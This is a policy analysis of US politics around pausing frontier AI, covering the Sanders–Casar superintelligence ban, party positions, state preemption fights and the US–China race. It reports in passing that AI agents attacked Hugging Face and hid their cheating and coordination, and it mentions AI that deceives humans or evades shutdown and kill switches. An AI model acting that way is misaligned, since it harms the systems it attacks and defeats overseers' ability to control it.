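The definition of superintelligence became narrower between Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprints. The summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the release, a system has to exceed people across most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity. The change matters because today's best models arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks, but it is much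 harder to argue that they exceed people at most of them.

A separate prohibition might take effect sooner. The bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and coordination. On a strict reading of "deceive", the ban could cover models that companies have already built.

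All other frontier work would stop until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written its rules. Developers could restart once they had complied with those rules, without the proof of safety that PauseAI demands. A president who disliked the pause could try to end it by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules, but the pause would continue indefinitely if a president left the department empty out of dislike for it.

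The pause could easily last for years even under a willing president. Congress last created a cabinet department, Homeland Security, in 2002. It opened about three months after the law passed, but most of its staff came from existing agencies. An AI department would have to hire scarce specialists and write most of its rules from scratch.

Strict safety rules would follow the pause. A company would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. The department, advised by a board of scientists, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

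The charter has a precedent on the anti-monopoly side of the party. In 2018 Warren proposed requiring every American company with more than $1 billion in revenue to get a federal charter, which the government could revoke for serious misconduct. Sanders and Casar apply the same idea to a single industry.

A person who broke the bans could spend up to 20 years in prison. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", an order to dissolve and permanently stop doing business (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The company might also have to surrender its technology for destruction. Sanders said he modeled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

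The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to hold back its development. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The domestic pause would not depend on a treaty, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory pause without one. He told the Pro-Human Assembly that domestic guardrails were the best way to show that the country was serious about a deal.

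### Who supports the bill

The bill started with two sponsors, Sanders in the Senate and Casar in the House. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has nearly 100 members, but his sponsorship doesn't commit the others. Food & Water Watch's petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists the bill as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493. Neither the petition nor the release of 23 September names any other legislator. El-Sayed campaigned for a ban and takes his Senate seat in January, so he is an obvious candidate to join them.

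Outside Congress, the petition is an encouraging sign for the pause campaigns because Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that came to AI through water and electricity, is now also asking its supporters to back a ban on superintelligence. Individual employees of AI companies have also endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that people "shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These employees have technical authority but bring few votes. The Los Angeles Times did not name any unions among the supporters it listed.

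Some groups that take the danger seriously have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for pushing Congress to act but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. If AI safety advocates decline to endorse the bill, a cautious Democrat can also decline without seeming to dismiss the risk.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In September they argued that it should be one of their party's top priorities if Democrats won both chambers, Common Dreams reports. Democrats have since won both, but the party's leaders have other priorities.

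### What the leadership plans for January 2027

Schumer's office, quoted by WFTV, promises comprehensive AI legislation that deals with risks to national security, workers and consumers "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation". That last goal is compatible with audits and liability but hard to reconcile with a halt that applies only to American companies. Schumer's most specific commitment is on data centers. Two days after the election, he said that protecting consumers from the energy costs of data center expansion would be among his priorities.

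In 2024, a bipartisan working group he formed recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado now says there is "a perception that we haven't done anything" since.

Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, set up a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy in December 2025 to build the party's expertise, partly through meetings with AI companies. He put Lieu, the sponsor of the kill-switch bill, in charge with Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee. In November 2026, three House Democrats announced the AI Safety and Innovation caucus to work on security risks.

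Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has the most developed plan for frontier AI. Her staff told Reuters that she wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and the law to make clear that companies can be liable when their systems cause harm. Her FRONTIER Act, which has a Republican cosponsor, would add independent audits of the companies and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. An earlier draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), opened with a title on governing frontier AI and a section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models.

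Among other Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promises "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation, and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York wants rules on how AI companies use personal data. El-Sayed campaigned for an independent agency to police the companies. Almost all of these proposals fall under safety rules or outside the four demands. Trahan's emergency power comes closest to a pause, but it would apply to a model that looked dangerous, not to the whole frontier.

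Sanders is likely to gain some power of his own as chair of the Senate committee on health, education and labor, where he could hold hearings on jobs and call executives to testify. But the Senate sent his data-center bill to the Commerce Committee, and his superintelligence bill could easily go there too, so he may not control what happens to either.

### Banning AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, is the issue on which mainstream Democrats have come closest to supporting a pause. Sen. John Hickenlooper raised it on 19 November in a letter to the two candidates for Senate leader (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for a day-one plan covering outside evaluation, cyber and biological risks, and clear rules for companies. He then suggested that Democrats "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", so that AI could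 not advance by itself beyond human control.

The word "consider" doesn't commit anyone to anything, but the idea is more radical than the rest of the letter. Casar's bill also bans what he calls "AI building AI", but Amodei would impose only a waiting period.

How close such a ban comes to a pause depends on how broadly it is defined. If it applied only to AI that designed and trained a successor with no human involved, a company could comply by keeping a few engineers in charge, and development would hardly slow. If it covered any substantial use of AI in AI research, companies would have to give up one of their main ways of working. The sponsors' September release describes models that can already automate research to build smarter AI. The broad version would still allow people to improve models by hand, so it would slow development severely but not stop it.

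Hickenlooper also made a political argument for his proposed select committee on AI, a temporary Senate committee on one subject. He wrote that it could help make Democrats "the party Americans trust" to act in their interests. Neither party owns the issue yet, so he is probably right that Democrats have something to gain. But Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and even Sanders did not immediately support the proposal.

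### The contest between Schumer and Van Hollen

Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper within days. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), he promised to move bipartisan bills through the Senate, create a joint committee of both chambers and push existing committees to oversee the industry. The bills would require independent evaluation of the leading companies and hold developers liable for harm. He also wanted to address the costs of data centers, tighten export controls and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995.

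He asked for a full Senate vote on a bill that would stop large online platforms from favoring their own products, either to please anti-monopoly Democrats or because he agrees with them. He also went further than Hickenlooper on recursive self-improvement, saying that legislation should prohibit the kind that could let AI agents evade kill switches and other controls. He did not propose a general pause or a ban on superintelligence.

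Schumer beat Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December. The result is weak evidence of the caucus's views on AI, because other issues were at stake. WPXI reports that the two men agree on most issues and that Van Hollen ran on the need for a new face after Schumer's decade in charge. Progressive groups were angry that Schumer had voted with Republicans in 2025 to keep the government open, and some wanted stronger opposition to Israel's war in Gaza. Some senators wanted more chances of promotion. On the other side, Schumer had recruited several of the winning candidates and raised money for them.

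The ballot was also secret. Six senators and senators-elect, including Sanders and El-Sayed, had publicly promised to vote for Van Hollen, so the reasons behind about half of his 12 votes are unknown. A Van Hollen victory would have made AI more prominent in the Senate's work and perhaps improved the chances of a ban on some forms of recursive self-improvement, but it would not have made a pause the party's policy.

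### Why party leaders stop short of a pause

A pause would divide the Democratic coalition far more than independent testing, which nearly all of its factions can accept. If companies expected a long halt, they might cancel data centers, and construction unions would lose work. Abundance Democrats would give up growth, and anti-monopoly Democrats would have to trust a powerful licensing department.

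Leaders also have new members to protect. Hickenlooper boasted in his letter of victories in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, and many of the incoming senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states. They have more to lose than Sanders does from a proposal that opponents will call a gift to China. Investors gave them another warning when technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly from fear that the new Congress would slow AI down. (Investors also doubted that the industry's huge spending would pay off, so Congress can't take all the blame.)

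Trump's veto is a weaker explanation than it seems. Parties often pass bills they know the president will reject, because a veto shows voters where each side stands. If Democratic leaders thought a pause would win them votes in 2028, the veto would be no reason to keep quiet about it. The veto matters more if they want to change the law before then. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could insert AI rules into the routine bills that Congress must pass each year. A testing requirement might become law that way, but a halt to frontier development almost certainly wouldn't.

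Many Democrats may sincerely think that a pause is the wrong remedy, so tactics may not fully explain their position. Hickenlooper wrote that the short-term risk of a catastrophic incident is growing, but he still put outside evaluation first. Those views are consistent if evaluators can recognize a dangerous model in time and the government can then stop it. Sanders doubts that companies should get as far as building such a model. He told reporters that if company leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. This disagreement is about how well tests work, so a change of party leader would not settle it.

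### The likely candidates for 2028

Newsom has changed his position the most. In 2024 he vetoed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. A year later he signed a weaker law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to study new safety rules, including whether to require a kill switch, as the bill he vetoed would have done.

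Governor Wes Moore of Maryland released a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Representative Ro Khanna, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, called that week for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois proposed in February 2026 to suspend new tax breaks for data centers for two years, which would make the centers more expensive to build but not forbid them.

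As vice president, Kamala Harris argued in a 2023 speech in London that AI's existential threats should include harms people already suffer, such as losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. Many Democrats find that argument attractive because it treats AI's threats as existential and still leads to ordinary regulation. It gives them little reason to stop development of a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

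If Ocasio-Cortez runs, she would be the Democratic primary candidate closest to supporting some kind of halt, because she worked with Sanders on a proposed data center moratorium. But the moratorium would end once Congress passed a safety law, and a law like Trahan's would let companies keep training stronger models.

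## How deep is the Republican split over AI?

Any federal pause before 2029 would need Republican votes. In September 2026 Republicans were arguing publicly about AI, but mostly over whether to trust technology companies, whether states may regulate them and how to protect children from chatbots. Few wanted to stop frontier AI development.

### Trump, Sacks and Johnson

Trump expects AI to outdo the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks China would gain whatever the United States gave up by slowing down. He also sees little need for new laws. In the posts where he called AI catastrophe a hoax, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times.

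Trump is open to some controls on AI. He had earlier spoken in favor of kill switches, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The day before his posts, he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. But he opposes standing rules that companies must satisfy before they act. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

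Trump and his advisers also doubt the companies' motives. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes Trump asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suspects the companies of wanting a federal approval process that "supersedes product liability", because a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits. He also accused them of seeking an exemption from antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. Many of Trump's allies in venture capital are also suspicious of the companies' motives, according to Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026).

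Sacks may be right about the companies' motive. But they have little to fear from such lawsuits unless their products can do serious damage, so his argument is a better reason to distrust the rules they want than to dismiss their warnings.

House Speaker Mike Johnson takes the danger more seriously than Trump does but reaches nearly the same conclusion. In WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, he calls AI "serious" and says that labs should slow down if they want to, but that the country "cannot have a moratorium". He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main labs. According to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), he also complained that legislatures tend to "cover things up with red tape and hyper regulation".

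### The White House accord

Trump brought company leaders to the White House on 29 September, and together they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Their leaders made four commitments:

- to monitor their models during training and use, with controls against hacking and against biological and chemical threats;
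- to have an internal team check that those controls work;
- to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- to put an independent committee of the board in charge of the process.

The accord is one page long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

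The accord's commitments resemble safety rules, but no regulator can enforce them, and they do not specify a level of danger at which a company must stop training. Republicans who oppose legislation can now reply that the companies have already promised to police themselves.

The accord's title is confusing because Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, where the phrase now means AI in general. The change is awkward for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence, since in official language that now sounds like a ban on all AI.

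Trump was equally untroubled by opposition to data centers. When a reporter asked whether his support for them could hurt Republicans in November, he said the companies would make "massive contributions to communities", according to The Free Press Journal's *'Unites States'* (2026). Five weeks later, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

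### What the dissenters want

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, is the best-known dissenter, and his demands have become milder. In June 2025, he said of AI development, "It must be stopped", according to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025). By September 2026, he wanted regulation and a slower pace but not a halt to American AI, according to NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). He asked for immediate executive action while Congress worked on a long-term law, and suggested a regulator like the Atomic Energy Commission, which once controlled American nuclear technology.

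Bannon wants to "shut down" Chinese AI. He would cut China off from American technology and expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies, which he thinks would give Washington time to build its regulator. The expulsions could also slow American AI. Of 100 top Chinese AI researchers working at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions years later, according to a Carnegie Endowment study cited by NPR.

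Bannon shares Sacks's suspicion that new rules could protect the largest laboratories from competition, but unlike Sacks, he wants the government to intervene. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), he asks whether the "tech bros" or the American people will "run the deal". Either a pause or a strong regulator would take decisions away from the companies, and Bannon now favors a regulator.

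Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told AP that he wanted to protect workers, children online and people "threatened by data centers", and to make sure that frontier models "are not going to blow up the internet and/or the world". He opened an investigation into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and has introduced several AI bills, some of them with Democrats. According to WYSO, one of his proposals, the GUARD Act, would limit children's access to AI companions and make it a crime to produce a sexually explicit chatbot. His aims include safety rules, but not an AI pause or a ban on superintelligence.

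Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida has joined Sanders in seeking legislation against AI's greatest dangers, the Los Angeles Times reports. Her call for a special session of Congress might have given supporters of a pause a chance to be heard, but it did not commit her to voting with them.

Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, came closer to asking for a pause. He said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so the government could catch up. But he lost to El-Sayed, so he won't have a vote in the Senate.

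Among Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida has challenged Trump most openly. His proposed "AI bill of rights" covers data privacy, parental controls and the use of people's names and likenesses without their consent. In spring 2026 he signed a law restricting the construction of data centers, which he blames for higher electricity bills, according to The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of '28*.

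Family-policy groups have similar priorities. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which works on marriage and child welfare, told NPR in an interview carried by WYSO that Texas, Florida and Utah had led the way in holding technology companies accountable while Congress did little. He fears that a federal ban on state AI laws would leave nobody regulating the companies. Neither DeSantis's proposals for Florida nor the GUARD Act in Congress would delay the training of any frontier model in California.

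### The Senate vote of July 2025

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is the best test of the dissenters' strength because they have fought Trump's allies over it and won. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. This moratorium would have restricted state legislatures, not AI developers.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision so that a state could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years (The Texas Tribune, *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*, 2025). Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole also endangered states' access to $42 billion in broadband funding.

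Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin led the Republican opposition. A simple majority could remove the provision, and Democrats held 47 seats, so those four Republicans were enough if every Democrat joined them.

Blackburn briefly accepted a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and people's likenesses, but then withdrew her support. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

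The vote tally makes Republican dissent look larger than it was, because even Cruz voted to strike the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail. By September he was calling the idea "not at all dead", according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. The handful of Republicans who opposed the moratorium before the vote are a better measure of the dissent, and they were enough to defeat it in 2025.

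### Preemption after the vote

Republican lawmakers tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Sacks said the administration would spare child safety laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). DeSantis replied that "an executive order can't block states" and that Florida would go on regulating.

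Trump's order had not overridden any Florida law, but it still helped to block DeSantis' AI bill. When DeSantis called a special session in spring 2026, the state Senate voted 37 to 1 for the bill, but the Republican speaker of the Florida House, Daniel Perez, refused to take it up. Perez cited Trump's order and said that the federal government should handle AI policy, as CBS News' *Florida House again rejects Gov. Ron DeSantis' AI, vaccine measures* reports.

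Colorado also retreated in May 2026, replacing its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not fully explain the change, because Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the original act when he signed it.

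The White House returned to Congress in March with a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". House Republican leaders hoped to add preemption of state AI laws to a package of bills on children's online safety (PYMNTS, *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

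The narrower FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That month the Federal Trade Commission also voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation.

None of these efforts had produced a preemption law by the end of November 2026, and the election has made such a law less likely. Trahan now wants a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. Lau and colleagues report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes.

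### Why the same coalition can't pass a pause

Opponents of preemption succeed if Congress does nothing. In 2025, four Republican senators could remove a preemption clause from a bill that their party needed to pass. A pause would require a new law, and four Republicans would not be enough even with every Democrat's support, because Trump could veto the bill.

The opponents also didn't have to agree with one another. Democrats wanted to keep consumer protections, and family groups wanted to keep laws that protect children. Senator John Cornyn of Texas worried about the AI law that Governor Greg Abbott had just signed, but he told The Texas Tribune that he doubted Congress could write rules that would "keep up with the evolving technology". All of them could support striking the same clause, but a pause would require them to agree on a threshold, penalties and an agency to enforce them.

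The case for states' rights can work against a pause, which would need a great deal of federal power. A conservative who doesn't want Washington to override Florida's chatbot rules has good reason to distrust a federal department that decides who may build AI. Republicans like Paul, a libertarian, helped defeat preemption because they dislike federal power, so he is especially unlikely to vote for a pause.

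Republican voters care less about AI than Democratic voters do, so they give their politicians less reason to oppose Trump on it. In the NBC exit poll, 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, compared with 65% of Democrats, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

### Republicans since the midterms

Losing Congress doesn't seem to have changed Trump's mind about AI. Around the time of the election, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and that only "foolish leadership" would turn down its riches.

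Other Republicans have been willing to act on narrower questions. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill from Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. Democrats had 47 votes, so at least 26 Republicans supported it. But the bill's protections concern who pays for data centers and would not stop companies from building them.

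Johnson, too, has backed one restriction. He and Jeffries both want the annual defense bill to limit chip exports, which would slow Chinese developers rather than American ones. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill-switch bill, now co-chairs the House AI Safety and Innovation caucus with two Democrats. Lau and colleagues report that its members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

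Cruz has moved furthest from his old position. In May 2025 he cited the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s as a model for AI and called Europe's approach "heavy-handed", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. In September 2026 he told CNN that "we need substantially more regulation when it comes to AI". His shift may be partly due to the 2028 presidential race. The American Conservative expects him to run against Vice President JD Vance, who has compared warnings about AI to a "Trojan horse" for harmful regulation.

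After the election, Cruz said he hoped Republicans and Democrats would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the new Congress, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports. He also said taking the subject away from existing committees, including his own, "makes no sense".

Cruz is probably thinking of something like the bill that Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota has been writing with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate. It would require developers to test their models with government experts for nuclear and biological threats, and Cruz said in September that he hoped it would gain support. He and Thune could be two of the four Republicans that such a bill needs to overcome a filibuster. Neither has said he would vote for a pause, and Thune told AP that he wanted guardrails that would not harm "our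 ability to stay ahead in the AI race".

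## How does the race with China compete with the case for slowing down?

Like Thune, many Democrats who favor safety rules want to stay ahead of China, and a pause in itself looks dangerous to them. Anyone who asks them to stop frontier AI must persuade them either that losing control of AI is worse than losing the race to China, or that both countries could stop racing.

### Two threats with opposite remedies

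Securitization means presenting something as an existential threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker with some authority claims that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the speaker can do things ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency spending or suspending the usual rules. Until then the speaker has only made a "securitizing move". The threat itself may be real or imaginary.

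American politicians now make two such moves about AI.

| Step | AI as a contest the United States must not lose | AI as a threat to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Trump, Johnson, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Sanders, Coxon, researchers such as Hinton |
| Threat | China builds the most powerful AI first | People lose control of AI, whoever builds it |
| Object to be protected | The United States | Humanity |
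| Audience | Congress, voters, company heads | Congress, voters, other governments |
| Exceptional measure | Clear away legal obstacles, build quickly and deny China chips | Pause frontier AI and ban superintelligence |

Racing China and slowing down are conflicting remedies because they respond to different dangers. A stronger American model makes Americans safer if the danger is Chinese AI, but it brings the danger closer if the danger is any AI that people can't control.

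Bessent made the first case in November, when he said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defense was "for our labs to continue at the frontier" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He was wrong about the attacks, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. But someone who knows that might still want American companies to find weaknesses in American software before Chinese hackers do.

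People who want the United States to win the AI race and people who want to slow AI development can both support denying chips to China, because it slows one of the countries that might build superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill therefore includes export controls.

It is easier to persuade people to race China than to slow down. *High vs. Low AGI*, a 2025 paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, argues that broader strategic competition makes audiences more willing to accept that a technology is a security matter. Americans have heard for years about Chinese factories, spies and missiles, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

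### Why threats to humanity lose to rivalry

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why governments do so little about dangers that threaten everyone. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy that would protect humankind instead of one country. He warned that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse.

Nathan Sears's doctoral dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, attributes the failures to rivalry between great powers. No world government exists to take emergency measures on humanity's behalf, so the most powerful states have to agree to take them. Sears thought that agreement depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups influenced the government, and what leaders believed about the threat. When these conditions favor national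 security, leaders fear the rival state more than the shared danger.

One of his cases is the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage the most dangerous nuclear facilities, inspect the rest and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later.

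Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened itself to inspectors while the Americans still had the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed without knowing what Soviet laboratories were doing. President Truman told Baruch not to throw away the country's gun until the rest of the world could not arm. A United Nations commission backed the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

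Sears's explanation fits this case well, but he studied only three cases, and other scholars explain similar failures differently. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find existing accounts of the nuclear and climate failures unconvincing. They look instead at how people think about time, because calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time could run out. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) blames nuclear powers' reluctance to disarm partly on their need for a stable sense of who they are. If either explanation is right, better relations between the US and China might not be enough to produce an AI pause.

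AI also differs from the bomb in a way that could help the pause campaigns. Truman had no reason to fear that the United States would lose control of its bombs and be harmed by them, but a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have a selfish reason not to build one.

### The case against stopping first

If American companies pause and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese companies catch up, then pull ahead, and an authoritarian government ends up with the most powerful AI. The danger that worried the Americans is still there, but they have less influence over how anyone handles it. A pause that binds only the more cautious country could therefore leave the world less safe than no pause.

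Even people who think superintelligence could kill everyone can accept this argument, as long as they believe American developers would be more careful than Chinese ones. Amodei holds something close to this view.

A treaty would solve the problem only if each side could detect cheating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but concedes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that current measures of its capabilities are imprecise. A laboratory could keep improving its training methods on a few computers while its largest data center stood idle.

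Skeptics have a good example in biological weapons. Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and three years later both countries signed a convention banning them. The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet government secretly built up an enormous biological weapons program. Nixon's decision probably did little to weaken the United States, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but a country that stopped developing AI might have no such substitute.

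### A reciprocal pause and how to check it

PauseAI proposes an international treaty so that no country has to stop alone. A government could also pass a conditional pause that takes effect only when China adopts one, or start with a short halt and extend it only if China joins. These versions address the objection that a pause would hand China the lead, but they depend almost entirely on China's cooperation.

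How much trust they need depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. Give a mutual pause a value of 1 to each country. Let V be the value of building superintelligence alone and keeping control of it, and let p be the chance of losing control, which is worth 0. Then breaking the pause pays only if

(1 − p) × V > 1

If sole control is worth twice as much as the pause, cheating pays whenever the chance of disaster is below 50%. If it is worth only a quarter more, cheating stops paying once that chance reaches 20%. So two frightened governments could keep a pause going without much trust, while a government that thinks the danger is tiny would need to fear getting caught. (The formula leaves out detection and the possibility of stopping halfway, so it shows only which way the incentives run.)

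Supporters of a treaty hope to catch cheats by monitoring chips. Frontier training takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can manufacture, and the data centers that hold them use too much electricity to hide easily. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they were used for. This could make a secret frontier training run much harder, though it would not catch every improvement in software.

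China's chip supply shows how hard the counting would be. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made before the latest American restrictions. It projected that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centers abroad by the end of 2027 and get another 7% through smuggling. Washington could monitor the rented chips without Beijing's permission, at least where the host country cooperates. It would need China's consent to inspect data centers inside China, and China would presumably ask to inspect American ones.

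Export controls may make monitoring harder in the long run. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can legally buy, have fallen as the country tries to build its own supply. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If so, there is still time to agree on a monitoring system while American firms know where many of the best chips go. American sales records will be of little use for monitoring once China can make enough of its own chips.

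### The American lead and the danger of racing

Campaigners can also argue that the leading country has room to slow down. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", and Bessent calls the lead obvious, though neither gave a figure in the November remarks that Frudd reports. If Chinese companies kept up their present pace while American ones paused, a nine-month lead would last at most nine months. That supports a short pause, or taking time to negotiate a longer one, but not an indefinite halt by one country.

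A lead may also be worth less than it seems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating, warns that a capable state could steal a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work. Stolen weights would give a rival much of the benefit of an American breakthrough without doing the research. Stopping new American breakthroughs would then slow the rival too, though perhaps less than the United States.

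The reply that depends least on China is that the race itself is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of the winner's AI. A country that fears permanent defeat might attack before its rival finishes. It might also hand more military decisions to machines to save time. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who is less worried about AI destroying nuclear deterrence, because he thinks countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence. But leaders in a crisis might still act on that fear.

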